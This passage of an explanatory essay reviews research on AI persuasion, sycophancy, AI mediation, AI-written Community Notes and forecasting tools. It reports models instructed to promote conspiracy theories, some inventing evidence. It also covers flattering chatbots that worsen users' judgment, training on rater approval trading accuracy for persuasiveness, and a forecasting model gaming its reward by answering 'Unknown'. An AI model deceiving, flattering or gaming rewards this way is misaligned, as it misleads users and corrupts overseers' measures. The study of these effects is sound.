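The follow-ups gave mixed results. Two months after the first attack on Trump, another gunman hid at one of his properties and was later charged with attempted assassination. People who had talked to the AI about the first attack had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. A month after the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church. Belief in conspiracies in general was 3.3 points lower, but there were signs that the treatment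 had affected who came back for the follow-up.

Distrust of AI weakens these effects without removing them. In *Just the Facts* and the earlier experiments, the conversation still reduced belief by about 10.7 points among people whose trust in AI was well below average. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar experiment on 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists about a policy. After three rounds with ChatGPT, their agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Suggesting beforehand that the chatbot was politically biased against them reduced its influence, so politicians who dislike what chatbots tell people could fight back by calling the chatbots biased.

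### The same abilities can mislead

If facts persuade people, AI might be better at spreading true beliefs than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

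| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them, and removing its safeguards made little difference. The researchers explicitly allowed the last three models to invent evidence, and most of them did so freely. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it.

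People couldn't tell that the AI was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments for the theories 4.11 out of 5 on average and its arguments against them 3.84, and their trust in AI rose more after it had misled them. User ratings would therefore have favoured the less honest version. But the damage was easy to repair. After another conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level.

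Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. In roughly 15% of those conversations, the model never really argued for the theory, and sometimes it argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it mostly used true facts, but picked suggestive ones and left out the context. A tool that checks one claim at a time would miss much of this, so Forethought's proposed fact-checkers would also have to detect what an argument leaves out.

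The results were more encouraging for what people planned to share. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After the AI argued against a theory, the share who would probably post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for a theory, the share rose by at most about 9 points, which was not statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, but the participants never published these posts.

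In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study of what makes AI persuasive. They had 19 language models talk to 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The most persuasive strategy was to tell the model to provide lots of facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation, compared with 8.3 points when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

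Greater persuasiveness usually came with lower accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers also trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds most, and used it to choose each chatbot's replies. For the open-source chatbots, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

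One model instructed to make things up was no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction, so the evidence doesn't show that lies are more persuasive than facts. The number of claims seems to matter most, and a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (about 6.6) were inaccurate, compared with 0.9 inaccurate claims in an average conversation. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained a month later, so people may keep a belief after forgetting the dubious claims behind it.

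In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 percentage points at moving people towards an assigned position. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and the AI wrote 294. The AI's lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. Because the contest measured only persuasion, it doesn't show whether the better-informed side would win a real debate, but it suggests that the side with the better AI would have a large advantage.

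Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 people in which AI persuaded some of them to sign petitions or give to charity. The researchers found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes predicted its effects on behaviour. Correcting a belief with an AI tool may therefore not improve the decisions that depend on it as much as one would hope.

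### Flattery

AI can also mislead people by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on personal conflicts. In one, people read an AI's reply to an imaginary dispute. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds. Both experiments randomly assigned people either a flattering AI, which endorsed their actions, or a non-flattering one. Flattery made people less inclined to behave generously, for example by trying to repair the relationship.

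There is no ground truth about who is to blame in a quarrel. In the imaginary quarrels, the replies without flattery matched what most people thought, so the experiment compared flattering replies with replies that reflected the majority view.

Flattery may also make people more confident. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which flattering models had this effect. Extra confidence without new evidence makes a well-calibrated person's beliefs less accurate. Suppose she gives each of a set of claims a 60% chance of being true, and 60% of them are true. Her expected Brier score is 0.24. If a chatbot's praise raises her confidence to 80% and nothing else changes, her score worsens to 0.28, although she will probably feel that she understands the subject better.

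### Agreement and approval

Experiments on group discussion mostly measure whether people agree and whether they like the process. The best known is a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group write their opinions on an issue, and one language model drafts several statements that might represent the whole group. Another model predicts how much each member would endorse each draft. The members then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

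*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part in April and May 2023. They rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and fairer than those of human mediators. The preference was fairly modest, with just over 56% preferring the AI's statements according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The groups also ended up less divided. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the system at first weighted the majority and minority in proportion to their size, but gave the minority too much weight after processing the criticisms.

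None of these measures shows that people's beliefs became more accurate, and many political questions have no correct answer. Even on a factual question, agreement can be misleading. Suppose three people give a false claim a 50%, 70% and 90% chance of being true. If they compromise on 70%, their average Brier score improves slightly, from 0.517 to 0.49, because the most mistaken person's score improves more than the least mistaken person's worsens. But the group's average belief is as wrong as before, and anyone who consulted the group would now see three people agreeing that the claim is probably true.

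*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus, so a system that searches for the most acceptable statement may get in the way of real deliberation. People also have to accept a machine as mediator, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which some groups were much less willing to take part if AI was involved.

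An AI can improve a conversation without proposing a compromise. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) describes an experiment in which an assistant suggested more constructive ways to phrase messages in political arguments. People could accept a suggestion, edit it or send their original message. The assistant improved the quality of the conversations and made people more committed to treating opponents fairly. These benefits are worthwhile, but the researchers were measuring civility, and people can be civil to each other while sharing a false belief.

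### Community Notes and who decides what is helpful

Community Notes on X also depends on agreement, but it looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then estimates each rater's general viewpoint from their past ratings, and in practice this is close to a position on the political left or right. It predicts a rating from four things:

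predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose four out of five raters are on the left and the rest are on the right. Everyone on the left and nobody on the right finds note A helpful, while 75% of each side finds note B helpful. In a simple vote, A would win by 80% to 75%. The algorithm instead estimates each note's slant and helpfulness separately. If a left-wing viewpoint is −1, a right-wing one is +1, the overall average is 0.5, and raters' generosity is ignored, then A's ratings fit a slant of −0.5 and a helpfulness of 0, while B's fit a slant of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.25. The algorithm therefore ranks B higher. X shows a note to everyone only if its helpfulness score is high enough, and the algorithm pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings, so in practice a note needs about ten ratings.

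This doesn't guarantee that notes are true. Both sides can share a mistake, and a correct note may stay hidden because one side dislikes it. But the notes that get through have a good record. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Both studies cover notes from before X let AI write them, and reposts measure what people share, which may differ from what they believe.

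For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer for three months. They used 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a 100-point scale, the AI notes scored about 10 points higher among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only about 1 point higher among right-leaning raters. Raters also credited the AI notes more often with neutral language and good sources.

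Even so, X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually came later and got fewer ratings. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. On this measure, the AI notes had a small but significant lead in average helpfulness, scoring 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the human notes.

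Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes for X's owner, SpaceXAI, and run its largest AI note writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X showed, so most of the AI notes came from the platform's own system rather than hobbyists' bots. It combines an ordinary Grok model with one that has extra training on notes people found helpful. Other models filter out weak drafts, and the system deletes notes that get bad early ratings, sometimes after only three ratings. Its notes took up only 22% of contributors' ratings, which matters because the volunteers' time is limited.

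The main benefit seems to be that more posts get a note. In September 2026, 86% more notes were shown each day than when AI writers started a year earlier. In June, 42% of the posts with a visible note had notes only from AI, and 30% had notes only from people. Some of the posts with only AI notes might otherwise have got a human one, since volunteers may not write a note when a good one already exists.

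An AI note writer trained on people's ratings could learn to write what raters like instead of what is true. Hackenburg and colleagues' training made chatbots more persuasive but slightly less accurate. The danger is probably smaller for notes, because raters with opposing views are harder to please with a one-sided claim and can follow the links. But both evaluations of AI notes relied on raters' judgments. An independent check of the notes' accuracy, like the one for notes about COVID-19 vaccines, would be much stronger evidence.

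### What purpose-built tools added

Ordinary chatbots produced most of the effects on individual beliefs. Participants in the political knowledge trials used them much as anyone might at home. The AI needed only about a page of instructions for the conversations about conspiracy theories, and in *Just the Facts* it worked as well when researchers told it to inform people instead of persuading them. Someone who asks a current chatbot for the evidence about a conspiracy theory may therefore get much of the benefit without a special tool. But the researchers paid people to take part and chose the AI's task. A committed believer at home may never ask, or may ask for evidence that supports the theory.

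Ordinary chatbots also produced most of the harmful effects, and developers' choices could change those effects a lot. An instruction to be accurate greatly reduced GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them even without one. People who want the public to have more accurate beliefs might achieve more by persuading AI companies to make such choices than by building another fact-checking app.

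The Habermas Machine and X's note writer are more clearly purpose-built. The Habermas Machine helped people agree, but people can agree on something false. The case that X's note writer improves accuracy is stronger, although the evidence is indirect. Much of its advantage over a chatbot comes from the notes appearing beside the post, where readers see them even if they hadn't doubted it.

None of these experiments gave some people a purpose-built tool and others a good ordinary chatbot, then tested both groups on questions with known answers. The closest was a forecasting experiment in which Schoenegger and colleagues gave the same model either careful or deliberately bad instructions. In their planned analysis, the careful instructions made no significant difference.

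## Have forecasts and reasoning tools changed important decisions?

Accurate beliefs do little good if they don't change what the people in charge decide. In spring 2026, people who had spent years on forecasting argued publicly about whether their work had changed any decisions. Marcus Abramovitch started the dispute with *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. Most of the evidence is about human forecasts, because bots have only recently become good enough to consult.

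### The case against

Abramovitch sees very few cases where a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision on something he cares about. He thinks effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, enough to expect visible results. Campaigners for farm animals can point to hundreds of millions of hens living outside cages, and the Against Malaria Foundation to about 200,000 lives saved. In the discussion, he put the cost of saving a child's life at about $5,000, so by his figures the money spent on forecasting could have saved about 20,000 children. He compares forecasting to cryptocurrency because he thinks enthusiasts start with a tool they love and look for problems it might solve, when they should start with a problem and then choose a tool.

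Some donors practise hits-based giving, which means backing many long shots in the hope that one succeeds hugely. Abramovitch replies that such donors also have to stop funding the ones that fail. He suspects donors kept funding forecasting because it had become part of the movement's culture. The game suits people who like being right when others are wrong. Someone who moves a prediction market from 57% to 53% can feel that she has made the world better informed, even if nobody uses the number.

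He infers from the lack of visible benefits that the spending achieved little. That inference is stronger the more visible any benefits would have been. Suppose someone starts out thinking the spending was equally likely to have been useful or useless. If useful spending had a 90% chance of producing public proof, the lack of proof should lower their probability that it was useful from 50% to 9%. If that chance was only 30%, their probability should fall only to 41%.

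### What the defence offered as evidence

Josh Rosenberg, the head of the Forecasting Research Institute, gave the most detailed reply. He began by declaring his conflict of interest, and Abramovitch answered that it is difficult to convince people of something when their job depends on not believing it. Rosenberg said much of the proof was private, but he conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream I've long had for it". He thinks people only began seriously trying to make forecasts useful to decision makers in the last few years, and his institute was little more than three years old.

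The table sorts his main examples by what an outsider can check.

| Rosenberg's example | What an outsider can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The institute informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards | The companies' published policies | Which parts the institute influenced, and whether they improved |
| It advised senior US national security officials | Nothing specific | What the officials asked and did |
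| It gave presentations to the Congressional Budget Office and to US and UK government bodies working on AI | Little, unless the agencies confirm it | Whether anyone used the material |
| It did commissioned research for Coefficient Giving's grantmaking | Little, without the research itself | Which grants would have been different |
| The International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and RAND reports cite its work | The citations | Whether any reader acted on them |
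| Its tournament helped inspire a call for better AI benchmarks | The text of the call | Whether the call would have happened anyway |

The examples that would matter most are the hardest to check because the work is confidential. Rosenberg says the institute has shown details of this work to its funders and had them assess its value. That is better than no check, but funders may be more lenient than others in judging a project they chose to support. Abramovitch offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and said he might change his mind if he saw the evidence.

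Citations are easy to find, but an author can cite a forecast to support a conclusion she had already reached. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch says organisations with diffuse benefits should at least count how often people cite or look up their work. He also wants the institute to estimate how much money a better decision was worth and how much the institute's work raised the chance of that decision.

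### A tournament and a $25 million call

The benchmark call is the best case for trying such an estimate because the funder publicly explained its reasons. In late 2022, the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together forecasters and subject experts to debate the chances of various catastrophes. Participants disagreed greatly about the danger from AI but broadly agreed on how quickly AI systems would improve on existing benchmarks.

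This meant the benchmarks couldn't settle the argument. A test result shifts the odds between two views by the ratio of the probabilities each side gave that result. If sceptics and worried experts both give a certain score an 80% chance, the ratio is 1, and reaching that score isn't evidence for either view. If sceptics give success on a harder test a 10% chance and worried experts give it 60%, success multiplies the odds in favour of the worried view by six.

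Coefficient Giving launched its call for new benchmarks in November 2023. It hoped that results from tests of consequential real-world work would bring people with opposing views closer together. It cites two reasons for needing such tests: the tournament's finding, and preliminary evidence from a follow-up study that harder, more realistic tests can change minds. It closed the call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants.

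Rosenberg says people told the institute that the tournament played a role in the call's conception and launch. The citation is consistent with this but doesn't show that the tournament caused the call. Coefficient also gave reasons that didn't depend on the tournament. Most benchmarks asked chatbots self-contained questions, and many tests of agents used games or simple web searches. Researchers on all sides were already complaining about these limitations. Coefficient was also already funding the institute, so it was unusually likely to listen to it.

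Under Abramovitch's method, the tournament's credit depends heavily on the missing figures. Suppose the $25 million did 20% more good than the funder's next best use of the money, a gain worth $5 million. If the tournament raised the chance of the call by 10 percentage points, its credit is $500,000. If the call was nearly certain anyway, its credit is close to zero. The 20% and 10-point figures are invented, and only the people who planned the call could improve on them.

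The tournament's useful finding here was also about what people believed, and it would have been just as useful if their forecasts had been wrong. A funder might have learned the same thing from a cheaper survey, although people may think harder about their answers in a tournament. In a companion call, Coefficient Giving named the tournament as an example of the expert forecasting it wanted to fund, and was especially interested in conditional forecasts.

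### Is forecasting only useful for AI?

One commenter wrote that Rosenberg's reply would be mostly empty without its arguments about AI, and that the institute's kind of forecasting should therefore have to compete with other AI safety work. Rosenberg broadly agreed.

Rosenberg proposed treating the work as "AI measurement", a funding category alongside AI governance and technical safety research. It would produce evidence on how soon AI will reach certain abilities, how dangerous it is in biology and cybersecurity, and how well particular policies, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would work. He compares the institute with Epoch AI, Our World in Data and policy think tanks, whose benefits are also spread thinly over many users. He has been disappointed by most attempts to evaluate such organisations. The comparison is fair, but as Abramovitch pointed out, it doesn't explain why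 a donor should choose forecasting over other work whose benefits are just as widely spread.

Even wrong forecasts can be useful, because they help show whose predictions to trust. Rosenberg's example is the economic impact of AI, which governments will probably spend many billions of dollars addressing. Leading economists mostly expect gradual change, while some AI researchers expect something much more dramatic. If both groups record their predictions now, officials can later see whom to trust. This works only if officials check the record and the predictions resolve before the money is spent.

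The criticism applies less well to forecasting in general. The economist Eva Vivalt, who is involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, uses forecasts to plan experiments. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect. If forecasters expect half the effect the researchers had hoped for, the experiment needs four times as many people. Because researchers already have this formula, a forecast directly changes how many participants they decide to recruit.

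Abramovitch had suggested just asking three smart people what they think. Vivalt answered that this is itself forecasting, and that people know small groups work well only because researchers studied them. In her research, averaging forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and simple adjustments cut the remaining error by about another 60%, which together would remove about 84% of the original error.

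Another commenter has used prediction markets on nuclear war to help decide when to evacuate Lighthaven, a conference venue, and how many emergency supplies to keep there. These markets' prices understate the risk, because a trader who correctly bets on a nuclear attack can't enjoy the winnings if civilisation collapses. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 4%, and in a quarter of those cases money becomes worthless. Traders will care only about the other 99% of possible futures, in which an attack happens 3% of the time, so the price will be about 3 cents on the dollar instead of 4. Someone who plans to evacuate at a 4% risk should therefore leave when the price reaches 3 cents.

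In animal welfare, one commenter thought research on how hard it is to produce cultivated meat had plausibly moved millions of dollars to better uses, such as cage-free campaigns. Another wasn't sure it had moved people's views in the right direction. Abramovitch said the Lighthaven example hadn't changed his mind, though he later called it one of the best defences he had heard. These cases show that forecasts outside AI can affect decisions, but they account for far less than $100 million.

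People can also easily overestimate how much forecasts influence decisions. One participant initially thought there was about a 70% chance that prediction markets had changed history when the Democrats replaced Joe Biden as their 2024 candidate. After hearing about a book in which the key people seemed to follow the polls closely and ignore the markets, the participant lowered the estimate to about 42%.

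### Could forecasts make policy worse?

A forecast can also change a decision for the worse. One critic recalled that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI at only 1%, which the critic considered ludicrously low. The critic argued that if AI companies took advice from such people, the institute may have made their safety policies worse. Another objection was that the companies ignore their own policies when profits are at stake and would have behaved the same without the institute's advice.

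Rosenberg replied that the institute's work for these companies had mostly concerned biological and cybersecurity risks and ways to reduce them. He said superforecasters and specialists had tended to agree on those topics. His reply answers the charge that generalists were overruling specialists, but both groups can make the same mistake, as they did when they badly underestimated how soon AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad. Rosenberg has been underwhelmed by both groups' forecasts of AI progress.

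An underestimate can do more harm than having no forecast. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss if a model had a dangerous ability. The safeguard is worth building if the chance of this is above 10%. Say the true chance is 30%, and a cautious manager would build the safeguard if she had no forecast. If a respected panel estimates 5%, she skips it, and the expected cost rises from $1 million to $3 million.

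The institute has found very large disagreements about bigger risks. In a later study, it asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32% among people worried about AI and 1% among sceptics. The forecast an official gets on such a question will therefore depend mainly on who is on the panel. Rosenberg says the institute is trying to identify which people forecast AI best and wants more forecasts from people who expect AI to transform society soon. Until it has results, advice on these risks should probably show both groups' answers instead of averaging them.

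### Why forecasting spread slowly

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden guesses that forecasting practices are useful, but not useful enough to let newcomers easily outcompete experienced professionals such as bankers. On his account, the professionals therefore face little pressure to change, and their culture changes slowly. Finnveden says he doesn't know much about why forecasting wasn't more widely adopted.

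The founder of Inkling Markets and Cultivate Labs has sold forecasting systems since 2006, and the two companies have worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. According to the founder, clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because senior leaders didn't use the results, never because the forecasts weren't accurate enough. Acting on a forecast might have required a manager to admit a mistake or give up some control. The founder says managers liked forecasts that supported their plans and ignored those that didn't, including very accurate ones about product launches and overspending.

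This is one seller's account, and clients who disliked the product may have given polite reasons for leaving. But it fits what 80,000 Hours had suspected about bureaucratic barriers, and it covers far more organisations than any other evidence in the dispute. It also suggests that funders were wrong to support platforms, tournaments and research on accuracy, which produce measurable results, when the harder problem was getting leaders to use the forecasts.

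Other writers put more of the blame on the forecasts themselves. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* judges forecasts mainly by how actionable they are, much as Coefficient Giving did in its call for AI reasoning tools. Forecasts on many popular questions are hard to act on. Forecasting whether a particular safeguard will work would be more useful, but outsiders often lack the internal information needed to do so.

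Readers also learn little from a probability given without reasoning. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, which FutureSearch published in 2024, notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both hired forecasters. The forecasters and company experts probably had excellent discussions, but readers of the published results saw few of their arguments. FutureSearch sells forecasts with detailed reasoning, so it has a commercial interest in this complaint.

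Forecasting may help decision-makers more through the discussion it prompts than through the forecasts themselves. When a Founders Pledge employee investigated the organisation's grant to a security think tank, almost everyone interviewed saw good forecasts as a by-product and valued the process for making people ask clearer questions, discuss disagreements openly and break their reasoning into steps. The employee, a superforecaster, thought further improvements in precision were probably not worth funding, because no important institution would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%.

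Abramovitch draws a harsher conclusion from slow adoption. He points out that people took up chatbots almost as soon as companies announced them, and he distrusts any product that supposedly just needs better marketing. But seat belts and childproof medicine caps save lives, and they also took concerted effort to spread. A product spreads quickly when the person who chooses it benefits from it. A forecast may benefit the public but embarrass the official who commissioned it. Slow adoption is therefore weaker evidence against forecasting than it would be against a new phone.

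### Will AI forecasts spread faster?

Finnveden expects AI forecasting to be adopted more easily than human forecasting. Developers already measure AI systems numerically, so nobody has to overcome a profession's reluctance to have its accuracy measured. He also expects AI to become so much better than human experts that organisations will have strong incentives to use it. But he suspects that working with governments would be slow, and tentatively suggests improving the tools elsewhere first.

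AI would also remove one of the two reasons Cultivate Labs' clients gave for leaving, since bots can forecast without hundreds of employees taking part. Rosenberg thinks AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. Officials could ask the question they care about, give the system confidential documents, and get a detailed explanation. This would help with the complaints about irrelevant questions, missing information and unexplained numbers.

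Using AI to make forecasts wouldn't change the incentives of a manager who doesn't want to hear bad news. It might even make the forecasts easier to ignore, because dismissing a bot doesn't offend any colleagues, whereas dismissing a forecast by 200 employees might. Competition could overcome this in business if companies that listen to good forecasts take customers from those that don't, but government departments rarely face such competition. Vivalt suggests that AI systems may use forecasts in their own work more readily than people do. If organisations let AI agents make more of their routine decisions, forecasts could affect those decisions without any manager having to back down.

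Reports of actual use are still hard to interpret. Rosenberg says ForecastBench interested senior US national security officials because it suggested that AI would match top human forecasters within about a year. He counts this as decision makers "paying attention to and using forecasts". But he describes interest in a forecast about AI's abilities, and an official can find that forecast alarming without ever asking an AI for one.

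The director of the Swift Centre said in the same discussion that the centre had informed decisions at leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. He also said he was about to join one of the country's most influential decision-making committees on secondment, to improve its forecasting and scenario analysis. He didn't name the policy or the committee, or say whether AI made any of the forecasts. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers often predict the results of their grants to test and refine their judgment. It hasn't said how often those predictions change which grants it makes.

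The clearest case of an institution adopting an AI reasoning tool is X, which lets AI systems write Community Notes. They write about half of the visible notes. X may have found this easier to adopt than a government would find forecasts, because the notes correct other people's posts and don't require anyone at X to abandon a plan. The case shows that an institution will adopt such a tool when it fits an existing product, but not that the tool improves the institution's own decisions.

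### What a convincing test would measure

To show that a forecast helped, researchers would need to know what the decision maker would have done without it and whether the new choice turned out better. Testimonials rarely cover either. Vivalt is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which could directly show what decision makers would have done without them.

Giving forecasts to a random half of decision makers would be an inefficient way to test whether forecasts improve results, because most forecasts will agree with what people already plan to do. Suppose a funder's grants succeed half the time. Forecasts conflict with its plans in one case out of ten, and following them in those cases raises the success rate from 50% to 70%. The overall success rate then rises by only two percentage points. Researchers would need nearly 10,000 decisions in each group to have an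 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level.

Researchers could do much better by getting a forecast for every decision but hiding it at first. The decision maker would write down her plan and what she would do at different probabilities. The researchers would then look only at the cases where the forecast conflicted with her plan, and reveal the forecast in a random half of them. They would now be looking for a difference of 20 percentage points, which takes about 100 cases in each group. Finding that many conflicts would take roughly 2,000 decisions. If people followed the forecast only half the time, the difference would shrink to 10 points and the trial would need about four times as many decisions.

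Getting 2,000 hidden forecasts from human panels would be very expensive, but bots could produce them cheaply. A large grantmaker or a company that approves many projects could run the trial on its own decisions. The trial should also give some decision makers the opinions of three well-informed colleagues, as Abramovitch suggested, or an ordinary chatbot. Otherwise it might show only that a second opinion helps.

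A trial like this can't cover one-off decisions, such as whether to release a dangerous model or sign a treaty on AI. For those, the best available evidence would be a dated record of what the decision makers intended before they saw the forecast and why they changed their minds. If the record must stay secret, an outside reviewer who didn't fund the work could read it and publish a verdict. Even if the reviewer found that the forecast had changed the decision, it would take much longer to learn whether the change was for the better.

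## What stays worth doing once AI systems can build the tools themselves?

A team that builds a forecasting bot or a fact-checker may find a year later that a general assistant does the job just as well. Lukas Finnveden warned of this in a 2024 essay for Forethought. He thought it was easy to make AI better at forecasting or reasoning in the short run. But he expected much of that work to stop mattering after a couple of years, because extra computing power would make some of it unnecessary and companies with more money would do other parts better.

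### Projects that better models overtake

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation end up beating methods that encode human knowledge, and by a large margin. AI researchers call this the bitter lesson. It happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, so far more of it becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. If the amount were fixed, teaching a system what experts know would be one of the few ways to improve it.

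In forecasting, a developer might make a bot estimate a base rate first and then adjust it in fixed steps. Finnveden expects later systems to use base rates where they help, without being told to. Metaculus estimated that good engineering is worth about nine months of progress in general models, so a team that stopped working would keep its lead for roughly that long. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, about a Metaculus contest in early 2025, describes a bot that came 4th, 17th and then 44th in successive quarters, apparently because its rivals had improved. Bot makers can still gain by getting better information. *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?*, a survey from spring 2026, advises them to work more on how their bots do research than on how they reason.

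Finnveden therefore recommends work that becomes more useful as computation gets cheaper, such as finding ways to generate large amounts of training data. He would let companies build what they already have strong reasons to build, such as agents that can work for longer or use software made for people. He also values showing AI companies and governments what the tools could do, because a demonstration can persuade them to invest even if its software is soon obsolete. He isn't sure this would work, since people may judge AI by how clever it seems in general.

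These rules leave fairly little for others to do, because the leading AI companies have a lot of computing power and good reasons to use it. The best candidates are projects that benefit from more computation but have few paying customers. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals similarly asked for work that AI companies "may not provide by default". Researchers have since made progress on two of the projects Finnveden suggested.

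### Questions that software writes and answers

Comparing forecasters takes a lot of questions. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's expected Brier score is only 0.01 lower. Researchers would need about 660 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Human-run platforms produce good questions slowly, so Finnveden wanted AI to write them and look up the answers.

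*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes forecasting questions and resolves them automatically. FutureSearch developed it with Coefficient Giving's support. Starting from a text such as a news article, an AI agent searches the web and proposes up to seven rough questions, and another agent writes exact rules for deciding each answer. Other agents then reject questions that are trivial, ambiguous or hard for software to resolve. From 2,500 texts, the system wrote 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, including whether the United States would record at least 2,000 measles cases in 2025. After the deadlines had passed, three agents looked up each answer, and when they disagreed, the system added a fourth that used a different model.

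A human expert checked 100 of the answers and found four mistakes. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions were too flawed to keep, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 8.4%, so the software may be no better. Checking took the expert 13 minutes per question, so resolving the whole set by hand would have taken about 325 hours. Stronger models also got better scores, as they should if the questions test forecasting skill.

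The system works best on events that somebody reports. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. Answering it required searching a database, but the three main agents found no news of the additions and wrongly assumed they hadn't happened. A bot trained on such answers could learn to copy the mistake. Questions about whether a large institution would, within three months, do what it had announced nearly always resolved "no". That pattern is useful for a bot to learn, but learning it doesn't take hundreds of questions.

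Automatically generated questions can also train forecasting models. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, usually names or places, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on them. On 302 later questions, it got a better Brier score than an open model with 120 billion parameters, although some larger models named the right answer more often.

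More than 40% of the questions the software had selected contained their own answer, and training without fixing this made the model worse. When the reward was only a version of the Brier score, the model also answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Under that reward, a guess with a 5% chance of being right, given with 5% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.0025, barely more than the zero for "Unknown". Adding a point for each correct answer raises the expected reward to 0.0525. With this change, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

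In *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model forecasts the same event on several past dates and can search only the news available by each date. Access to this news improved the Brier scores of all 12 models tested. The best model scored 0.546 and the market 0.498 (lower is better), on a scale that isn't comparable with scores for yes/no questions. Researchers can test a new model on the same past dates without waiting for new events.

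These methods should outlast the questions they produce. Any fixed set of questions loses value because newer models may already know the answers, but people can run the same software on last month's news to generate new ones. The software meets Finnveden's first condition because more computation produces more questions. It meets the second less clearly, since AI companies could easily build the same thing if they decided that forecasting was good training for their models.

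### Models that stop at a past date

A ten-year forecast made today can't be scored for ten years. Finnveden therefore wanted capable models trained without any data from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years. Researchers could score these models' forecasts about those years immediately and learn which kinds of reasoning work over long periods.

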